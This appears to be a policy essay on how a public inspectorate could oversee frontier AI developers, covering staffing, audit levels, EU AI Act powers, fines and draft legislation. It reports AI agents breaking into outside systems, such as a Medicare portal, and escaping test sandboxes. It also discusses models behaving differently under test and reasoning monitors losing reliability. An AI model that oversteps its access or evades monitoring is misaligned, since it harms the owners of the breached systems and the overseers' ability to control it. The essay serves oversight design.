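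Few industries have teams like this because they are expensive, and a government can justify the expense only where there are few firms and an accident could do great harm. There are few frontier AI developers now, and an accident at one probably could do great harm.

The main danger is capture, because officials who spend years with one company may come to see things its way. Outsiders may not notice, since these officials have wide discretion and work largely in confidence. Horner dined with mill owners and still prosecuted them, but a system should not depend on finding inspectors as independent as he was.

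The factory inspectors' circuits helped keep them free of local ties. Regulators in banking and nuclear power have similar safeguards, such as moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years. Such rotation would fit badly with six-year contracts, since an official who moved after five years would have only one year left to learn about a second company.

Supervisors can also examine one subject across several firms, such as how all six developers protect their models from theft. This makes it easier to see when one team has become too lenient. It also shows risks that spread from one firm to another, which bank supervisors missed before the 2008 crisis because they examined each bank separately. The factory inspectors had no such check, and Horner could not overrule James Stuart's lenient decisions in Scotland. Six teams would need one head with the authority to decide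 what counts as a breach.

Brussels is a long way from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A team that cannot afford the journey will either stay at home or let the company help with transport, as the mill owners did with their carriages. The travel budget should therefore cover all expenses, including meals.

Of the three models, dedicated teams suit frontier AI best, provided their members are public officials with an inspector's powers and proper careers. This combines the first and third models. Auditors would still be useful for routine checks and for skills a team needs only occasionally. But they should not be the main defence, because they have no legal power to make a developer show them what it would rather withhold.

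### Recruits from the developers

Overseers already hire from the companies they oversee. According to Transformer, Simon Möller joined the AI Office's safety unit from Google. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute, and Jade Leung joined it after working at OpenAI. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Overseers also recruit from each other. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, and one of the Office's early safety specialists had come from the institute.

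A ban on such recruits would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are built. As with the factory inspectors, a stake in the industry is a greater danger than experience in it. AI specialists often have a financial stake because developers pay staff partly in shares. According to an article summarised by Uuk, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for stock market listings. After a listing, a former employee could hold shares worth far more than a lifetime of government salary.

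Recruits should therefore sell any shares in AI developers before they start. Those who cannot yet sell should hand their shares to a trustee with instructions to sell at the first opportunity. Until the shares are sold, they should do no work on any developer, not just their old employer, because someone with shares in one developer also gains when an inspector is hard on its rivals.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move in either direction between industry and audit roles. These would suit public inspectors too. An inspector hired from a developer would not inspect that company for, say, two years, but could inspect the others at once, so the inspectorate would lose little. Restricting inspectors who leave is harder, because a long ban on working for developers makes the job less attractive to recruits.

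Suppose a specialist who could earn $1 million a year at a developer instead spends four years as an inspector on $120,000 a year. The specialist gives up $880,000 a year, or $3.52 million in all. If the inspectorate then bars the specialist from the industry for a year but keeps paying the salary, the specialist gives up another $880,000, which raises the total by a quarter. By this rough calculation, a paid cooling-off year would deter some candidates, but many fewer than the pay gap already does. If the year were unpaid, the specialist would give up $1 million instead of $880,000, and the government would save only $120,000.

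The Commission says only that its new posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. It could publish how those rules apply to shares and to jobs after the contract ends, since candidates will want to know before they apply.

Some former employees will not mind the lower pay because they have already made enough money. Horner had a private income too, and it may have made him harder to influence. But an inspectorate that relied on the rich would have few candidates, most of them from the most successful companies. It should also recruit from universities, security firms and non-profit testing groups. J. M. Foster, the miner, wanted sub-inspectors chosen from among the workmen, and a similar approach here would be to hire engineers who have run a developer's safety tests. They know where the weak points are, and have less reason to defend the company's past decisions than the executives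 who made them.

### Inspectors who use the companies' own AI

An AI inspectorate will want to use AI, because a good model can read thousands of pages of a developer's documents, write test software and look for contradictions in what the company has told the regulator over time. This would ease the shortage of skilled staff time more cheaply than hiring, but the best models come from the companies under inspection.

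Governments already accept help of this kind. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government is investing £100 million. Ministers might hesitate to offend companies that support the laboratory on this scale, even though it will not inspect anybody.

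For an inspectorate, such help would be like the mill owner's carriage, but with extra risks. A developer that supplies the tool could withdraw it during a dispute. If the inspectors' questions pass through the developer's computers, the developer might be able to see what they are looking for, much as news of Horner's arrival used to reach the next mill before he did. A model might also assess its own developer's work more leniently, even if no one intended it to.

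An inspectorate can reduce these risks by paying the normal price and by never relying on a developer's model to examine that developer. It could use a rival's model instead, but that model may be biased against the developer, so a person should check anything important. For the most sensitive work, it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on government computers to keep the inspectors' questions private. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other kinds of work, but reading documents and sorting evidence seldom requires the newest model, so the privacy is worth a few months' delay.

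### A team for one developer

The team below has 18 people, within the range the Federal Reserve used for its largest banks. The roles follow the job profiles in the Commission's call for applicants. The numbers only illustrate how a government might divide the work.

| Role | People | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team leader, with a technical background | 1 | Decides what to examine; deals with the company's leadership |
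| Model evaluators | 5 | Design and run tests; repeat some of the developer's own |
| Security specialists | 3 | Check how well the company protects its models from theft and misuse |
| Specialists in particular risks | 2 | Judge dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control |
| Software and infrastructure engineers | 2 | Build testing tools; follow how the company uses its computing power |
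| Risk-management examiners | 2 | Examine how the company makes and records safety decisions |
| Lawyers | 2 | Draft demands for information; prepare cases |
| Operations officer | 1 | Tracks deadlines, files and correspondence |

Thirteen of the 18 staff need technical expertise, and their pay largely determines the cost. The next table compares three levels of pay for them. It assumes that four of the other five earn $90,000 and the operations officer earns $55,000, and that pensions, offices and management add 50% to salary costs. It also includes $400,000 a year for travel and $2 million for the computing needed for tests. The computing figure is the least certain, and a team that had to pay for very large tests could spend much more.

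| | Top of current AI Office range | Higher specialist pay | Close to developers' pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary of each technical specialist | $120,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| All salaries | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $13.4 million |
| Pensions, offices, management | $1.0 million | $2.8 million | $6.7 million |
| Travel and computing | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
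| **One team, per year** | **$5.4 million** | **$10.8 million** | **$22.5 million** |
| **Six teams, per year** | **$32 million** | **$65 million** | **$135 million** |

At the middle level, one team would cost slightly more than the American centre's annual budget. At the highest level, six teams would cost about as much each year as Britain initially gave its institute. These sums are large for a regulator but very small for the companies. Christoph puts 3 per cent of Alphabet's yearly turnover at more than €9 billion, so a levy of $22.5 million would be less than 0.01 per cent of that turnover.

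The middle level is the most realistic. Few governments would pay an inspector $1 million, and they probably don't need to, because many specialists accept less for work they think is important. But $400,000 is more than three times the top of the AI Office's range. The EU's pay scales are rigid, so the Commission would need a special one for these posts, which other officials would resent.

Six teams would need 108 people. The AI Office's two enforcement units will have about 111 if they fill all the posts planned for 2027, but those units also have other duties. Pour Demain's figure of 160 would leave about 50 people to deal with smaller developers, compare the large ones with each other and build shared tools.

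The hardest part would be finding the 78 technical specialists. Britain's institute had about 90 technical staff within two years of its founding, so a government can hire that many if it pays above its usual scale and recruits from abroad.

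## What should AI inspectors be able to see?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

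The EU had more warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI notified it under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Yet in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. An inspector would want those answers within days. A government that cannot see a developer's work for itself learns only what the developer notices and reports.

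### Factory evidence and its AI counterparts

Each kind of evidence that factory inspectors used has a rough equivalent in an AI company, often with the same weakness.

| In the mill | Its weakness | In an AI company | Its weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to the workrooms | News of the inspector travelled ahead | Access to the model; visits to offices and data centres | The developer may be able to watch the tests |
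| Registers and time books | The owner's staff wrote them | Logs of training, testing and deployment | The developer decides what to log |
| Surgeons' age certificates | The child at work might not be the child the surgeon saw | Third-party evaluations | The model in use might not be the one the evaluator tested |
| Lit windows at night | They showed that the mill was running, not who was in it | Records of computing power used | They show that the chips were busy, not what they were doing |
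| Tip-offs from workers | The informant could lose his job | Whistleblower channels | Only a few people may know the secret |

Factory inspectors had a single right to enter a mill, but AI inspectors can be given different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an inspector can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. An inspector may also need versions of the model without its safety features, to find out what it could do if those features failed.

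Horner could not keep his arrival secret, and an inspector who tests a model on the developer's own servers has similar trouble keeping the tests secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the tests. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions inspectors ask and train its next model to answer them well.

Logs are better evidence than a mill's register in one respect, because software writes most of them as events happen. But a developer can leave an activity out of the logs. To check for this, an AI inspector could ask engineers what they ran in a particular week and then compare their answers with the logs, just as the inspector at Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. questioned the boys before opening the time book.

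Inspectors could also use computing records for a check similar to Horner's calculation of whether a mill could have run with the children its owner admitted to. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs show 60 million hours of training, testing and customer use, and the chips were idle for 5 million, 7 million hours are missing. That is enough to run 10,000 chips for 29 days, so somebody may have trained a model that is not in the logs. A fault in the logging software could also explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of tracking compute accounting, and warn that it is technically hard to do well.

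A developer can change a model after a third-party evaluator has finished testing it, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Rickards's office found a similar weakness in age certificates, and its surgeons kept duplicates and compared them with the children at work. Auditors can make a similar comparison using a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's answers, to check whether customers are using the model that was tested.

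### What Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow

The AI Office's powers to look for such evidence come mainly from two articles of the AI Act. In order of use, they work like this:

1. **Dialogue.** The Office may begin with a structured dialogue with the developer. It does not have to.
2. **A request for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can also ask it to send a request.
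3. **An evaluation.** If the information is not enough, or the Office wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can ask for access through an API, the connection that software uses to send a model questions, or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Act's preamble, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), says independent experts should be able to carry out evaluations on the Office's behalf.

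The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This protects developers from vague demands. It also tells them what the Office is looking for and gives them time to prepare.

Neither article mentions interviews. A developer's authorised representatives answer a request, and its lawyers may answer for them, although the company remains responsible for what they say. The AI Office could invite a safety engineer to a dialogue, but the articles give it no express right to insist or to exclude the engineer's manager. This is probably the most serious gap in its powers, because engineers often know about doubts that nobody wrote down. Factory inspectors gained the right to question workers alone in 1844, and the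 EU could close the gap by giving the AI Office the same right.

It is also unclear how early the Office can look. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, much as mill owners had to notify the Factory Office when they opened a factory. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act generally exempts testing before release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. If it does not, the Office can examine a finished model but not the earlier stage when the best-known accidents of 2026 happened.

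### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, which rules out the date of 29 August given in some accounts. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September.

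The Office had reason to use a formal power. In March an official had said that some smaller developers were forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's account suggests that this number refers to questions about copyright, which went to companies that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries. The Office sent questions about safety and security to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it was already in close contact with others. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes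 that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than it sounded.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models, and the buildings that house them, against theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The question about evaluators was a good one, because an evaluator with three weeks of black-box access can honestly report finding nothing, and a reader who doesn't know about those limits will trust the report too much.

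But all the answers come from the developers. Several civil society groups have asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. Uuk gives two of their examples, claims about the use of computing power and claims about the results of evaluations. The Office could check the first with compute accounting and the second by repeating some of a developer's tests under Article 92.

The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. More questions followed in November. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and might open formal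 investigations that month.

Five months is not long for a legal investigation into a large company, but AI developers release new models every few months. The company may be selling a newer model by the time the Office understands what went wrong with the old one.

### What can an auditor rule out?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for private auditors, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the higher levels, an auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The levels are equally useful for deciding what an inspector should see.

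| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
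| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; interviews with staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself; collusion between several parties |
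| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks on the chips themselves and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates by the proposal's own account. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as already feasible and projected that AAL-2 would be by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

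The main difference between the audit levels is whether auditors can catch lies or only mistakes. AAL-1 auditors largely accept what the company says. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is deceiving them and that the parts they sample are typical. An auditor who samples the wrong parts will miss the offence, as Horner did on his first search at Earby.

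Suppose a developer trains a model in secret, with no safeguards, for its own researchers to use. An AAL-1 auditor would never hear of it. An AAL-2 auditor might notice a gap in the computing records, but not reliably. An AAL-3 auditor should find the model if the training run was large, and an AAL-4 auditor should find it even if the run was fairly small. A government worried about secret models therefore gains little from making developers buy more AAL-1 audits, even if many different firms carry them out.

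Legal powers can make up for some missing technical access. A private auditor at AAL-2 has to assume that the company is honest, whereas the AI Office can fine a developer for a misleading answer. The threat of a fine makes the company's statements more credible, but only if the Office has some chance of discovering a lie. As a weaker substitute, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

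An inspectorate should aim for AAL-3 for the handful of leading developers. That level already includes the authority to examine anything, which is close to what the 1833 Act gave inspectors inside a mill. AAL-4 requires technology that nobody has yet shown to work at this scale, and may be justified only for checking a treaty between rival countries.

### Watching a company continuously

AAL-3 amounts to continuous supervision, like the dedicated teams that watch large American banks. One argument for it is that an AI developer changes too quickly for annual visits. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes:

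- **Once or twice a year:** how the company makes safety decisions, its security and its safety culture.
- **After particular events:** training runs, releases and serious incidents.
- **All the time, by automated monitoring:** how the live model behaves, how it is configured and what people use it for.

They would also let findings expire. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers and lapse if the developer changed either, whereas the age certificate of the girl near Bury had no such limit.

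Another argument is that a company can prepare for a check it can predict. If inspectors look only at a finished model and always run the same tests, the developer can tune the model to pass them. It is much harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask for any document on any day. Supervisors also learn what is normal at the company, so they are more likely to notice when a safety team shrinks or a test that used to take a month takes a week.

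Continuous supervision might not have given early warning of the Medicare breach, because an agent can make many thousands of requests in a day, more than any official could read. Someone would have needed to set an automatic alert for any agent that entered a system without permission. But a supervisor could have asked in May whether such an alert existed and seen in July what it had flagged.

The same difficulty affects everything supervisors read. They depend on the company to sort and summarise a huge amount of material, and staff who want to hide something can discuss it in person. Banks have similar problems, which is why their staff are not allowed to discuss business on private phones and messaging services. Occasional deep investigations help, because supervisors can check one summary against the original records.

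The US nuclear regulator goes further and keeps resident inspectors with offices at the plants. This suits an industry whose dangers lie in pipes, pumps and how control room staff work. AI inspectors can do most of their work remotely, because nearly everything they need to examine is on a computer. On-site offices would mainly help with interviews and with examining model weights that are too valuable to leave the building.

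### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), its members would take part while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December.

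Tanács noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just made similar suggestions in an essay, but argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic's conduct supports this. As Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the company did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later Amodei's essay committed it to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but the company made them itself and could reverse either one.

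Developers would have three obvious objections to such teams.

Inspectors would see research that competitors would pay a great deal for, and a team that moved from one company to another might pass on ideas without meaning to. Companies already handle this problem in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential papers but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A government could similarly assign a separate inspection team to each developer and let the teams share only safety information with each other.

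**Security.** Each person given access to a model's weights is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. This is the strongest objection, because a stolen model cannot be recovered. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and splitting the job so that no auditor sees everything. They also describe secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both the model and the test. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

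**Cost.** This objection is weak, because a leading developer could easily afford a levy of about $11 million a year for a dedicated team.

The EU faces a particular difficulty because most of the leading developers are American, and American export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the information. The EU can make access a condition of selling in Europe, but it cannot send officials into a building in San Francisco against the wishes of the company and the US government. A team that included American officials would have a better chance of getting access.

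Governments should be more cautious about giving inspectors the power to stop development than the power to look. Inspectors who had approved a training run every week for six months would share responsibility for the result, and would be reluctant to admit that it was dangerous. It would be safer for inspectors to report what they saw and for other officials to decide whether to stop the work. Parliament separated factory inspectors' powers in a similar way in 1844.

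Inspectors could provide most of the benefit of Hungary's plan without access to the weights. They could attend safety meetings, read incident reports and question engineers without having any means of stealing a model. The EU could begin with these powers, and allow inspectors to work with the weights only on the company's own machines.

### Tip-offs from staff and customers

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate channel, where they can complain if they think the model's developer has broken the Act (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies are somewhat like the rival mill owners who noticed lit windows at night, in that they can see when a model starts to behave differently but usually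 can't see why.

Employees can tell inspectors why. They could be as specific as the anonymous informant at Earby, for instance by naming the folder that contains a test result missing from the published report.

Informants are harder to keep anonymous in an AI laboratory than in a mill. Any of a mill's hundreds of workers might have seen children hurried into the privies, but perhaps five people know about a particular AI test. If the Office asks for that test's result two days after receiving a tip, the company can guess who talked. Inspectors should therefore hide requests prompted by tips among routine ones. At Earby, the sub-inspector carried out his usual examination before he had the privies searched. The Office could ask for all test results from a three-month period, or put the same question to several developers at once. Hiding a request is much easier for an inspectorate that asks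 for documents every week than for one that sends a formal letter twice a year.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for staff who report unrecorded computing or theft. The rewards in the 1833 Act had little effect, but the fines that paid for them were tiny and informants could not stay anonymous. A reward might work better today if it were enough to replace an engineer's lost salary and shares, and if the engineer could claim it without the company knowing. Rewards would also attract false claims, so inspectors would need to be able to check tips quickly.

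### Turning a promise into a rule

Even with excellent access, an inspector can enforce only a rule that a developer can clearly break, and many safety commitments are too vague for that. OpenAI made one such commitment when it released GPT-6 Astra. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, and a monitor, usually another model, reads that reasoning for signs that Astra is about to do something wrong. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that this monitoring had become harder and less reliable with Astra. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on Astra being well-behaved, and committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability.

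An inspector could hardly ever prove a breach of that promise, because it does not specify how to measure monitorability, how much loss counts, or when anyone must check. If the next model seemed worse, OpenAI could sincerely argue that it had improved in some other way. Parliament solved a similar problem with relays by replacing a limit on working hours with fixed working times.

A rule based on that lesson might read as follows. The numbers are invented for a case in which the monitor caught Astra in 900 of 1,000 runs of the same test.

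1. Before a new model does any work for customers or for the developer's own staff, the developer must put it through the inspectorate's monitoring test. The test consists of 1,000 runs in which the model breaks a rule, using tasks that the inspectorate chooses and keeps secret until the day.
2. A monitor that the inspectorate has approved reads the model's reasoning in each run. It must catch at least 880 of the 1,000.
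3. The developer must send the result and the full logs to the inspectorate at least 14 days before the model starts work.
4. The signature of every model at work must match that of a model with a passing result on file.

An inspector who finds a model in use with no passing result on file has found an offence, and doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous or that anyone meant to deceive. In the same way, a factory inspector who saw a woman at a machine at a quarter past six, outside legal hours, had found an offence.

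The test needs enough runs to limit the effect of luck on the score. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of a model's violations on average, it will usually score between about 880 and 920 in 1,000 runs, and the model will fail less than one time in fifty. If it catches only 85 per cent, the model will pass less than one time in 200. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 88, the model in the second case would pass about a quarter of the time, so the inspectorate would learn little from the test.

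Like the fixed working day, the rule would sometimes catch harmless cases, because a harmless model's reasoning can also be hard to read.

### No agreed measure of safety

More importantly, the comparison with the fixed day fails because a clock directly measured the long hours that Parliament wanted to prevent, while a monitoring score measures something that may be connected with safety. Nobody knows whether a model that scores 900 is safe enough, or how much more dangerous one that scores 850 would be. Models can also behave differently when tested.

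The way developers score a test can also change the result greatly. Martino Lena explains that when OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the dangerous task and had simply declined. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous tasks, completes 30, fails at 20 and refuses 50. By OpenAI's method it scores 80 per cent. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report 30 per cent, and one that left them out would report 60. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, since it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. But an inspector who compared only the percentages from two companies could easily conclude that the more cautious company had the more dangerous model.

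Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Each developer would have to say what it chose at each point and why, but the Office would not dictate the choice. That would make companies easier to compare and would cost little. It would not settle which choice was right, and she argues that better science alone cannot settle what counts as harmful.

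Inspectors of alkali works could enforce a limit on hydrogen chloride because chemists agreed on what the gas was and how to measure it. For AI, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, people do not even agree on how much a model must change before an earlier audit stops being valid. An inspector can establish that a developer ran a test, reported it honestly and released the same model it tested, but if the test is poor, that model could still be dangerous.

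## What sanctions and safeguards does an AI inspectorate need?

The European Commission can fine an AI developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From January 2027, New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, New York's maximum equals about eleven minutes of revenue, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion.

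### Penalties in force and proposed

The EU's 3 per cent maximum also applies to a developer that withholds information from the AI Office or refuses it access to a model. Christoph points out that EU law allows higher fines for online platforms (6 per cent) and for misuse of personal data (4 per cent). But the Commission imposes the AI fines itself, while 27 national authorities, some of them understaffed, enforce the data rules.

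California and New York cap penalties at fixed sums. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. New York's limit rises to $3 million for later violations.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would impose daily fines. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the fines could reach $1 million a day for an ordinary violation and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

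| Rule | Maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- |
| EU, any breach, including withholding information or access | $1.5 billion |
| New York, first violation | $1 million |
| California, each violation | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation lasting 30 days | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million |

### Would these fines deter a developer?

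As in the mills, a fine deters only if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the offence. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue skips the last month of safety testing, and the new model raises its revenue by 10 per cent that month. It gains $13.7 million a day, or about $410 million over 30 days.

The maximum EU fine would deter a developer that expects at least a 28 per cent chance of paying it. The New York fine would take back only one four-hundredth of the gain, even if the developer was certain to be fined. It works better against small offences. If a developer could save $500,000 by skipping an audit, a $1 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying was above 50 per cent.

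The gain in this example is revenue, and the profit would be smaller, but a company that releases first may win customers who stay for years. The larger uncertainty is whether the Commission would impose a fine near the maximum. In 1837 the Bolton magistrates fined the Ashworths a twentieth of what the law allowed. A twentieth of the EU maximum would be $75 million, less than a fifth of the gain.

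The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that fines will also come slowly. Christoph notes that it opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after the platform rules took effect, but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

Better inspection can make up for smaller fines. Raising the chance of a penalty from 10 to 50 per cent deters as much as multiplying the fine by five. No factory inspector with 250 mills could have raised the chance that much, but a team that knows one company well plausibly could.

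Fixed fines can also be smaller than the gain from breaking the law, even at the FRONTIER Act's highest rate. The developer in the example gains $13.7 million a day from its model, so it could defy an emergency order, pay $10 million a day and still keep $3.7 million. The bill partly deals with this by making wilful violations a crime, which exposes executives to prison, a penalty they cannot treat as a business expense. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would also remain a deterrent as developers grow.

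### Orders to correct or withdraw a model

The AI Office's orders to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model may deter a developer more than a fine, because an order stops the profit and a fine only reduces it. But an EU order covers only the European market, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its own research. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government suspend development and internal use. Neither law can retrieve an open-weight model after release, because anyone may already have copied it.

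Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a model because doing so would hurt businesses that rely on it and have done nothing wrong. An inspectorate therefore needs sanctions between a warning and a ban. It could order a developer to switch off one dangerous ability, stop the model from working unattended, or withhold it from new customers until it passes a test.

The EU's binding commitments could serve this purpose if each one came with a test, a pass mark and a date. Otherwise, the Commission would give up its investigation in return for commitments it could never prove the company had broken.

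### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill raises the question of who should be able to stop a model.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator, but the department could not block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

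Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the 37-page draft leaves the penalty amounts blank or in brackets. The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so in this respect it reaches further than existing law.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks |
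| When a court is involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Who checks the developer | Private bodies that the government licenses | Private evaluators that register with the government |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden |

Safety advocates objected strongly, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their main arguments. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin also thought the bill would probably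 make court orders harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticised the lack of licensing. Evaluators could certify themselves, so he expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft also gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could correct an early standard that turned out to be wrong.

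Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to give states a clearer role, including in setting standards for evaluators. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that the company was willing to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models, as they can on urgent dangers at work. The company wanted to guard the power to block models against abuse, but without setting the bar so high "that the power never gets used when it's needed".

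Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary ones, where officials can weigh harm against benefit, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. The government should therefore stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. But Mowshowitz also noted that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. Going to court first need not be slow if the law allows such an order.

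Hashim considers the draft better than the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research. The act lets officials raise its computing threshold, now 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it, so it could cover fewer dangerous models as developers learn to build them with less computing power.

### An official, a court or a panel of experts

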